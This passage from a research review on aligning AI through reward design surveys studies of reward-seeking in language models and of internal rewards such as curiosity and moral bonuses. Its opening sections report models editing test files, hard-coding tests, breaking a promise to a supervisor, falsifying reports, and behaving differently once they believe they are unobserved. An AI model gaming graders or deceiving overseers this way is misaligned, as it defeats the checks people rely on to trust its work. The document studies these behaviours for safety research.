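Training also may not go far enough to produce the highest-scoring motive. It can strengthen only behaviour that a system tries, and many current models probably finish training without discovering hacks that would have been rewarded. Narrow habits take less computation than reasoning about a grader, and a few of them may be enough to score well if the developer uses only a few kinds of reward. Mallen and Shlegeris also acknowledge that chance events early in training could affect which motives develop. An AI caught trying a crude hack might never try a subtler version that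 would have worked.

### Reward, return or influence

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Alex Mallen, explains that a system could seek several things closely tied to reward. The most familiar kind of reward-seeker wants a high score on the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as all the actions that share a score, so an episode need not be a single conversation. If a developer gives a model one score for doing a job and another for checking its own work afterwards, those are two episodes.

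A system could instead want a high return on its current action. Training reinforces each action according to the return from that point on. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. In that case, without discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, and the two kinds of system behave identically.

They differ if the developer gives separate credit to particular actions. Suppose a robot makes a delivery in three actions that share a final score of 10. The developer gives the middle action 3 extra points if the robot pauses to scan a shelf, but the delay cuts the shared score to 9. A system that wants the highest return on its middle action will pause, because 9 + 3 is more than 10, while a system that cares only about the shared score will not.

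A third possibility is that the system wants influence in deployment, even at the expense of reward. If developers credibly offer a very high reward for some harmful behaviour, a system that wants reward on the episode accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the behaviour out of it, while a system that wants influence declines because it could lose its influence by accepting. Developers test models before releasing them and rework those that behave badly, so a desire for influence may survive the whole process better than a desire for reward.

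These differences matter to anyone offering an AI a reward. A high score on the current episode is easy to provide, which is one reason some researchers hope to satisfy reward-seekers this way. A system that wants influence would value the score only if it improved the system's chances of being deployed. Mallen expects real systems to have mixed motives and calls the whole family "fitness-seekers". In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen writes that the misbehaviour of current AIs, such as hard-coding test cases and downplaying problems, is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

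### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested models directly for this kind of motive in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model seeks reward in this sense, changing those beliefs should change what it does.

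Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt is unreliable, because the model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead instilled beliefs about these preferences through training. They used a language model to write news articles, company memos, academic papers and other documents set in a fictional world, then trained the model under study to predict their text. The roughly 4,600 documents for each world described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on it, so that the model could not just imitate the behaviour.

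In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's preferences, which made the results hard to interpret. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model might follow a grader's preferences because it assumes that users share them.

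To prevent this, the researchers set the grader against an opposing authority. One copy of a model learns that the grader G prefers some feature f, while the opposing authority D prefers its opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies produce f:

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

R is the percentage of valid answers that contain the feature. The gap is 100 points if both copies always follow the grader and −100 if both always follow the opposing authority.

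Most of the features were coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The opposing authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Because a very common or very rare feature has little room to change, the researchers averaged their results on a log-odds scale. On this scale, rises from 50 to 73 per cent and from 95 to 98 per cent both count as about 1.

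### Checking the measure on known cases

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with one trained to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and note that the original model already leaned that way. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

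They then tested two reward hackers that Redwood Research had trained independently. Redwood had rewarded the models for code that passed its tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. This fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned to seek reward less strongly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the reward hackers seem to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

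### Reward-seeking during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of style feature, pair of authorities and direction of preference, then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

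On average, the grader gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the corresponding gaps changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear in two of the four sets of tasks that the researchers had also used to check their method, and the results were mixed in the other two.

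Højmark and colleagues then turned from coding style to honesty. They taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The copies broke it at these rates:

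| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before learning from any of the documents. So believing that the grader rewarded completion did not create the dishonesty, but believing that it rewarded honesty removed most of it. In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the model recalled the leadership's demand for honesty and considered what the grader would check. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and decided to go ahead. A second test, in which a model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one later.

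This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, though it comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment. If another model showed no gap, that could mean that it wasn't seeking reward or that it hadn't absorbed the documents.

### Other signs that models track their graders

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of o3 checkpoints, in which the prompt asks for one thing but hints that something else will earn reward. Later checkpoints followed the hint more often. They also did so when the hint mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not when it mentioned a "cost" or "loss". A late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that this would be misaligned. The released version of o3 followed the hint less often than that checkpoint,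 so further training probably reduced the tendency or at least made it less visible.

A model's written reasoning does not always reveal what it is doing. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

Anthropic has looked for similar signs in its models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor detected grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. Anthropic also found that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during the training of Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed that model's internal representation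 of the grader, the model earned less reward, so the representation affected its behaviour. But the effects were mostly on style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misconduct.

A companion post by Højmark and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), treats Anthropic's results as related evidence rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model may recognise a grader without trying to satisfy it, just as a student may know that an exam is graded without caring about the grade.

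### Wanting reward for itself or as a means

Even a large grader gap does not show why a model follows its grader. The model may value approval for itself, or it may want approval because a good score will stop developers from changing it or help it gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both, since both kinds of model act on their beliefs about what earns reward. The discussion accompanying the *Toy Environment* results does not settle o3's motives either. The late checkpoint speculated at such length about what its testers really wanted that its reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

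These experiments also do not directly test Turner's prediction. Turner's reward optimizer would take the reward without writing the program, whereas a model that uses double quotation marks to please a grader still writes it. The results therefore support a limited form of premise 2, that training can make a model act on what it believes will earn reward, whether or not it values reward for its own sake.

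This is both useful and dangerous for incentive alignment. The designer needs a system that responds to reward, and the late o3 checkpoint did. But the copy that broke its promise 87 per cent of the time had also learned that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, but this had almost no effect. The model became much more honest only when it believed that the grader would reward honesty.

Suppose a warehouse robot wants points and believes that scanners cover only the first four aisles. It has a reason to handle parcels carefully in those aisles, but not in the fifth. Mallen thinks a reward-seeker in deployment might act as if it were still in training, in case it is, or might act on its other motives once it is confident that it is not. Developers could keep grading it in deployment, but they would need a reliable grader wherever its behaviour mattered. Punishing carelessness in the fifth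 aisle might teach the robot only that this aisle has a scanner too. A robot that wants points as a means to something else is riskier still, because it has no reason to score well with a grader that can no longer affect what it wants.

If training has instead made the robot care about getting parcels delivered intact, it will be careful in the fifth aisle without being offered points. This is the better outcome for the designer, and training is more likely to produce it if caring about parcels earns at least as much reward as caring about points.

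## Choosing an internal reward that serves the designer's goal

Whether caring about parcels earns as much reward as caring about points depends on how well the designer chose the points. Premise 3 assumes that the designer can choose them well. The simplest choice is to give one point for each delivery and none for anything else. But a robot that starts out moving at random may never make a delivery, and then it has no reward to learn from. Designers therefore add internal rewards, such as a bonus for nearing the chute or entering an unfamiliar aisle, but the robot may then pursue the bonus at the expense of deliveries.

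### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of reward as a search. The designer first settles on a measure of success, which they call *fitness* because they model the designer on evolution. The designer then gives copies of a learner different reward functions, lets each copy live out a lifetime, and keeps the reward function whose learners had the highest average fitness:

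r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

The optimal reward, r*, is the reward function r in a set of candidates R that gives the learner the highest average fitness. The learner A equipped with the reward r is written A(r), and M is an environment drawn at random from P, a probability distribution over the environments the designer cares about. Their interaction, ⟨A(r), M⟩, partly depends on chance and produces a history h, which is everything the learner observes and does in its lifetime. F(h) is the fitness of that history, and 𝔼 is the average over environments and chance.

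The learner tries to maximise r and does not need to know F. If R includes the designer's own measure, r* cannot do worse than that measure on average, because the search could have picked it. The experiments tested whether some other reward does better.

### Opening empty boxes and searching for worms

In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions in a simulated 6-by-6 grid, with boxes in two of its four corners. To eat, the learner had to find a closed box, open it and eat on the next step, before the prey escaped. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. They measured fitness by the number of meals the learner ate. The candidate rewards could depend on the learner's hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on the learner's location.

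In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave 0.5 for having just eaten with both boxes open and 0.3 with only one open. A hungry learner usually received −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 when a box was half-open. Opening a box, even an empty one, was therefore slightly better than doing anything else. The learner spent the first half of its life opening boxes and learning the way between them, so it was ready when the food arrived.

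The best reward also made the learner run back and forth between the boxes, which usually produced more meals than waiting for one box to close. A learner rewarded only for being full tended to stay beside one box. A bonus for a useful activity can easily be too large. Some other rewards kept both boxes open even more often, but learners with those rewards opened boxes when they should have been eating.

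The second experiment used a 3-by-3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The learner could see the worm only when standing on it, and each time the learner ate a worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The learner planned ahead using a model built from its own experience, but the model did not keep track of which corridors the learner had just checked. It predicted food wherever the learner had found food before.

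Singh and colleagues gave this learner a reward for eating and a second reward for doing things it had not done recently. The second reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the learner last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action from one step ago earns 0, and repeating one from ten steps ago earns 0.9. The search gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the recency bonus a weight of 0.989. The average number of meals in 10,000 steps was:

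| Reward | Meals |
|---|---:|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 408.7 |

The designer cared only about meals, yet the learner that was rewarded only for meals did far worse than one that moved at random.

### Why a limited agent needs a different reward

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis attribute such results to the agent's limitations. They returned to the three corridors but let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching food could require planning eight steps ahead. An agent that plans only three steps ahead often finds that none of its plans earns any reward, so it picks one at random. A recency bonus makes it explore the corridors systematically until the worm is within its planning range.

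At a planning depth of zero, the bonus made no difference because the agent did not plan. At a depth of eight or more, rewarding only meals was optimal. At depths in between, the best internal reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limitations never needs a reward different from the designer's measure.

This matters for incentive alignment, whose advocates are mostly concerned with very capable systems. If the conjecture is right, a well-designed internal reward becomes less useful as a system improves, and the designer increasingly has to rely on the measure F itself. The researchers also searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so the experiment does not show what happens when an agent starts planning further ahead but keeps its old reward. Such an agent might keep wandering after it no longer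 needs to, because wandering earns most of its reward.

The best reward also depends on how the agent is limited. In another experiment, the shortest route to food ran through a dark room where the agent could not tell two locations apart. When rewarded only for eating, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, and it ate about 14 times per 1,000 steps. The best reward the search found was nearly the opposite of curiosity. It penalised the agent heavily, with a weight of −0.963, for going where its model of the world was wrong. It also included a small bonus for unfamiliar actions, so that the agent would build a model at all. With this reward, the agent learned to walk around the room and ate about 90 times per 1,000 steps, close to the best possible result for an agent that avoids the room.

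### Learning the reward

Trying 54,000 reward functions is practical only in a very small world. A technical report by Barto (2010) describes a faster method, which calculates how a small change in the reward function would affect fitness and repeatedly changes the function in the direction that raises fitness. Starting from random reward functions, the method found good ones in three small test worlds, including the one with the boxes.

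Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, train the policy and its internal reward together. In one test, an agent moves around a grid containing apples and poison. The external reward is 1 for an apple and −1 for poison, but it arrives ten steps late, which makes it hard for the agent to tell what caused it. The policy learns instead from the internal reward, a weighted sum of events that the program can count immediately, such as "agent eats apple". A second process adjusts the weights to reduce the angle between the direction in which the internal reward is changing the policy and the direction in which the external reward would change it. In five test domains, the agents learned faster and performed better than those trained with the comparison methods.

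With these methods, the designer doesn't have to write a reward for every step, which is useful when success is easy to count, as it is with meals and apples. But they all need a correct measure of success. If the external reward in the warehouse includes 4 points for every pick-up, the second process will search for an internal reward that teaches the robot to collect those points, and may find one that does so very well. The optimal reward problem therefore assumes that the designer has already solved the hardest part of premise 3, at least for the environments in P.

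### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who has a satisfactory external reward may still want to add extra rewards as hints, and needs to know that they will do no harm. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recount two well-known failures. Researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for moving towards a goal, and it rode in small circles, collecting the reward each time it turned towards the goal. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated, touching it repeatedly.

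Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might express how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

B(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. To see why the bonus is safe, add up all the bonuses that an agent receives as it passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

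[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term. If the agent continues indefinitely and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

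Suppose the potential is 0 at the shelves and 10 at the chute, and γ is 0.9. Going from the shelves to the chute earns the warehouse robot 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Going back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns nothing. If the designer had instead awarded 9 points for each approach to the chute, the robot could have earned points indefinitely by going back and forth.

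Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only form with such a guarantee. Any other bonus that depends on the states and the action changes the best policy in at least one environment.

If an episode ends after N steps, every term cancels except the last, γᴺΦ(s_N). The robot can influence this term by choosing where to be when the episode ends. Forbes and colleagues describe a simple remedy from 2017, which sets the potential to zero at the final step.

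With this remedy, the bonus preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that policy is bad. In the earlier example with γ at 0.5, dropping parcels returned 7 and delivering one returned 6.5. A starting potential of 2 would lower both returns by 2, to 5 and 4.5, so dropping parcels would still return more.

The guarantee also limits what such a bonus can do. Singh and colleagues point out that adding one is equivalent to starting the learner with different estimates of value, which it eventually replaces with estimates from experience. This can speed up learning, but the learner in the corridors could never find a good policy through its own planning, so it needed a bonus that permanently changed its behaviour.

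### Potentials that depend on what the agent has learned

A potential that depends only on the current state cannot reward novelty, since novelty depends on where the agent has already been. Forbes and colleagues therefore extended the method to bonuses that depend on the agent's past. In one version, the agent collects its internal rewards during an episode, and an adjustment at the last step cancels them all. In two small simulated worlds, this kept agents from settling on a bad policy and sometimes sped up training. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions, which rules out most rewards for empowerment.

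Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that cancelling the bonuses makes little sense when they reward information, because what an agent has learned is still useful after the episode ends. They instead treat learning itself as a decision problem. In a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, or BAMDP, the state includes the agent's whole history h as well as its position. The value of such a state has two parts. One is the value of being in that position given only what the agent believed at the start, and the other is the value added by what the agent has learned since. The bonus has the same form as before, but the potential now depends on the history:

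B(hₜ) = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

Here hₜ is the history up to step t. Lidayan and colleagues prove two results about these bonuses. The first is that in *meta-learning*, where one system searches for a good learning strategy for another, bonuses of this form never change which strategy is best, while any other form of bonus changes it in some setting.

The researchers tested this on a game with two levers, which pay out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The player has ten pulls and does not know which lever is which. When the researchers gave a bonus for every pull of whichever lever paid out first, the meta-learner learned to keep pulling that lever for too long, even when it was the worse lever and had paid out by luck. When they used the same count of pulls as a potential, the meta-learner improved faster than without a bonus and still reached the best strategy.

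The second result covers ordinary reinforcement learning and also requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall. Suppose an agent faces 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, and its potential is the number of different levers it has tried. Once it has tried them all, the potential stays at 100. With γ at 0.9, the bonus is then 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 at every step, whichever lever the agent pulls, so it no longer affects the agent's choice. In general, a potential that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually almost stop rising, after which the bonus can give no policy more than a tiny advantage.

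Lidayan and colleagues also tried this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to leave a valley by first backing up the opposite slope to gain speed. The car loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal. A direct bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught it to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential prevented this but did not help the car learn, possibly because the car lost the bonus each time it rolled back. The researchers had a proof to rely on, but they still had to think of the right potential. The greatest distance so far, smoothed to discount lucky runs, worked best. With it, the car explored further, learned to reach the goal sooner and did not exploit the bonus.

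### Curiosity as a reward

Researchers have tried many internal rewards, including ones for meeting an agent's own needs, moral conduct and confidence in an answer. Curiosity is an instructive example because it works well in many environments and researchers understand why it fails.

The usual version, which goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, rewards an agent for being surprised. The agent trains a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the model's error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as

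r = −log p(e(x′) | x, a)

x is the current observation, a the action and x′ the next observation. The function e encodes an image as a shorter list of numbers, and p is the probability that the model gave to the encoding that actually followed. The reward is higher when p is lower. In practice, the reward was the squared distance between the predicted and actual encodings. It should draw an agent towards unfamiliar places and decline as they become familiar.

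Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received no reward for scoring points and no signal that a game had ended. With one type of encoding, they still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. A curious agent playing Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that the game software broke down.

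In Breakout, where a player knocks out bricks with a ball, a curious agent sees new patterns as it hits more bricks. Losing brings back the original wall, which the agent can already predict very well, so it learns to avoid losing. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits such games because their designers built them to keep showing new things to players who make progress. Few warehouses are likely to be designed that way. Even in some games, novelty had little to do with the score, and curious agents could do worse than random ones.

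### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for its squared prediction error might find a screen that turns black or white at random whenever it presses a button. If black counts as 0 and white as 1, the best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every press and learning cannot reduce it. In a new corridor, the error is 1 on the first visit and falls to a quarter of its previous value on each later visit. With γ at 0.9, pressing the button forever returns 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 2.5, while walking the corridor over and over returns 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.25), or about 1.3, so the best policy is to stay and watch the screen.

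With the logarithmic reward, an agent with a perfect model of a screen that shows N equally likely images still earns log N per press on average. This is the screen's *entropy*, a measure of its unpredictability. Sixteen images give 4 bits per press and 256 give 8, so a more random screen is more attractive to the agent. Burda and colleagues add that even when the world is not truly random, a model will keep making errors if it is too simple, learns badly or sees only part of what is happening.

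Researchers tested the idea in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the first and a reward of 1 in the last. Agents trained only on that reward never found it. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

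Burda and colleagues built the maze because they had not noticed the problem in their game experiments. But it also occurs without a planted television. Forbes and colleagues mention a programmer who trained an agent to play Pokémon with an internal reward and ran into a version of the problem because the game's bushes are naturally "noisy".

The agent with the television has not tampered with its reward, so this is a failure of premise 3 rather than premise 4.

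### Repairs and their weaknesses

One repair trains the encoding e to keep only the information needed to work out which action the agent took, so the agent should ignore whatever it cannot affect, such as random flickering in the background. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this fails when the agent has a remote control for a TV, because the pictures then depend on its actions but are still unpredictable.

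Schmidhuber's own solution was to reward *learning progress*, the reduction in error over time. An agent then earns nothing for watching the black-and-white screen, because its prediction error stays at 0.25. But the designer has to measure a small change in a noisy quantity, and chance variation can look like progress. An agent could also make real progress on something useless. If a television repeated the same thousand films, an agent could earn reward for months by learning to predict them. What it learned would have no value in Lidayan and colleagues' terms, because it would not help the agent earn more of the real reward.

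*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) removes the need to predict the future. It uses two neural networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change, and it turns each state s into a list of numbers. The second, ĝ, learns to reproduce those numbers for the states that the agent visits. The reward is the remaining error:

r = ‖g(s) − ĝ(s)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but ĝ can match them only for states similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates a new state. In the paper's demonstration with handwritten digits, ĝ had a smaller error on new examples of a digit when it had trained on more examples of that digit. A screen with two random images soon yields little reward, because g always gives the same output for the same image and ĝ can learn both outputs.

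With this method, a powerful enough learner could in principle reproduce g on every input, and then nothing would seem new. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the reward fades as the second network learns to generalise, and that the method depends on starting the random network with suitable weights. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that the size of the reward is hard to interpret and that nobody can specify how fast it should decline with repeated visits, because that depends on the details of training. Forbes and colleagues note that agents tend to become risk-seeking after exhausting the easy sources of novelty. An agent might also keep watching a screen that never showed the same picture twice.

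*Impact-based* bonuses reward the agent for changing things. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning: A Brief Introduction* (Yuan, 2022) describes a version that measures how far an action moves the encoding of the state, then divides by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode. The division discourages an agent from repeatedly opening and closing the same door. It would do much less to discourage an agent from using a remote control to bring up random pictures on a screen if every picture counted as a new state. The bonus also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a robot carrying boxes could earn it by knocking over a vase.

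A more direct approach separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which it cannot. The 2021 work on noisy televisions trains the model to estimate how much of its error comes from unavoidable noise and rewards only the rest. On the black-and-white screen, a good estimate would be 0.25, which leaves a reward of zero. But a model can misclassify a complicated pattern as noise before it has learned the pattern, and the agent would then stop exploring the things it still had to learn.

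*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) compares the usual curiosity reward, which is based on prediction error, with one based on how much an observation changes the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world. In a simulated T-shaped maze, the two rewards helped about equally. After the researchers added walls that changed at random, agents rewarded for prediction error did significantly worse, and some walked in circles watching the walls. Agents given the other reward were unaffected. The result is encouraging, but the experiments used small simulated mazes, and the only trap in them was the kind of noise the method was meant to resist.

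Lidayan and colleagues rebuild curiosity rewards from two potentials. One depends on the current state and equals the prediction error of a model that stays fixed during the episode, which draws the agent towards novelty. The other depends on the agent's history and equals the best accuracy its learning model has achieved so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching television cannot raise this accuracy indefinitely. Even if the television has a high potential under the fixed model, an agent cannot maximise its total return by staying in front of it, because of the cancellation proved by Ng and colleagues. The designer can replace the fixed model and examples between episodes so that the agent does not run out of things to explore.

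This repair requires a real task reward for the potentials to protect, which the purely curious agents in the Atari games did not have. The proof also guarantees only that the distortion eventually becomes negligible, not how soon. Until then, the agent may still waste much of its time on the television.

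## Internal rewards for kindness and moral conduct

A curiosity bonus gives the warehouse robot no reason to slow down for a person in the aisle, so some researchers write moral values into the reward. This is appealing because anyone can read the formula and see which values it contains, whereas the values in a reward model trained on human preferences are implicit in a network's weights. But the designer still has to choose the right formula, as premise 3 requires, and the system still has to learn the value behind it.

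### A rule and a sum

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model, Gemma2-2b-it, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they score as follows:

| Model | Opponent | Model's points | Opponent's points | Sum |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
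| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Whatever the opponent does, the model gets one more point in that round by defecting, yet both players do better if both cooperate. The researchers took one moral reward from deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules, and another from utilitarianism, which judges them by everyone's welfare:

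rule-based reward = −ξ if the model defects after the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0

welfare-based reward = R_M + R_O

R_M and R_O are the points that the model and its opponent score in the round, and the researchers set the penalty ξ (xi) at 3. They also tried subtracting the penalty from the model's own points. Defecting against a steady cooperator then earns 4 − 3 = 1, while cooperating earns 3. With every reward, the model lost 6 for any answer that was not one of the two permitted moves.

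The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not just repeat what it had read about the game. It also asked which move the model would choose to get the highest score, so the moral rewards conflicted with the most natural reading of the question.

Training ran for 1,000 episodes, mostly against tit-for-tat, a program that copies its opponent's last move. The model that received only its own points as reward learned to defect nearly every time. Constant defection earns 1 point a round once tit-for-tat retaliates, while steady cooperation would earn 3, so the selfish reward failed to maximize even the model's own long-run score. This probably happened because the reward for each answer covered only that round.

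The moral rewards worked much as the researchers intended. With the rule-based reward, the model almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, and with the welfare-based reward, it settled into mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, it cooperated and defected about equally often but still followed the rule. The researchers also rewarded models for their own points for 500 episodes, then switched to a moral reward for 500 more. These models unlearned some of their selfishness and in later tests played much like models that had received only moral rewards.

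### How far the behaviour carried

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that played at random. The rule-trained model almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games, but it usually defected against an opponent that had just defected, so it seems to have been responding to the opponent's behaviour.

The welfare-trained model cooperated almost all the time, even in a game where defecting was the better choice. In that game, each player gets 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and nothing if they choose differently. Against an opponent that chooses at random, the two players' combined score averages 1 point if the model cooperates and 4 if it defects.

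The table for the prisoner's dilemma shows how this could happen. Cooperating raises the sum by 2 whatever the opponent does, so a model that cares about the total and a model that just always cooperates earn the same reward. Training on this game therefore cannot favour either. The same problem arises with the robot that learns to pursue the green light at the chute.

Other checks suggest that some of the learning was even shallower. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model kept choosing its usual label and so appeared very moral. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, because the model kept choosing the move in the familiar position. When the researchers described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, without any numbers, the models' choices were closer to random, although the morally trained models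 still leaned towards cooperation.

Tennant and colleagues prompted the untrained model to act as a deontologist or a utilitarian. It failed to give permitted answers, just as it had without this instruction, so the experiment does not show whether a moral reward works better than a moral directive. That comparison would have been especially useful for the argument about incentives. A larger model could probably have followed the instruction.

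*MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to reason according to a chosen moral theory, then tested it on unfamiliar dilemmas. The model's alignment score rose from about 0.21 to 0.96 for utilitarianism and to 0.66 for deontology, while virtue ethics remained difficult. The method can apparently teach either of two conflicting theories, so the designer still has to decide which one is right.

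*Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports the broadest transfer so far. Training a model only on numerical games, without any moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated interactive environments. The reduction occurred only with repeated public goods games, in which a group can contribute to something that benefits everyone, and only when the difficulty of the game suited the model. Two-player games of reciprocity, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, did not have this effect.

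### Mixing fixed and learned rewards

Tennant and colleagues point out that the welfare-based reward requires both players' points, or a reliable estimate of them, while the rule requires only a memory of the opponent's last move. A warehouse robot could easily check whether it had blocked an aisle, but it would struggle to work out how much the delay had affected each worker. In either case, someone has to specify the reward for each new environment.

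Moral rewards can also make a system easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but left models more vulnerable to selfish opponents. The welfare-based reward encourages the model to accept being exploited. If the opponent always defects, the model's reward is 4 when it cooperates and 2 when it retaliates.

*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, a position paper by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), lists further weaknesses of fixed moral rewards: they are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to users who want different things. It proposes combining them with learned reward models. The fixed part would provide a foundation that people can inspect, and the learned part would respond to the moral preferences of particular users.

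A lot depends on how the designer combines the rule with the learned model. If the designer adds their rewards together, a penalty of 3 for betraying a partner stops protecting the partner once the learned model gives the betrayal more than 3 extra points. The designer could make the rule absolute, but that would bring back the inflexibility that the learned model was meant to fix.

### The kindness objective

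Hewson, who wants AI systems to have an internal motive to be kind, also proposes a formula for it. In *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024), a kind system chooses its actions to maximise

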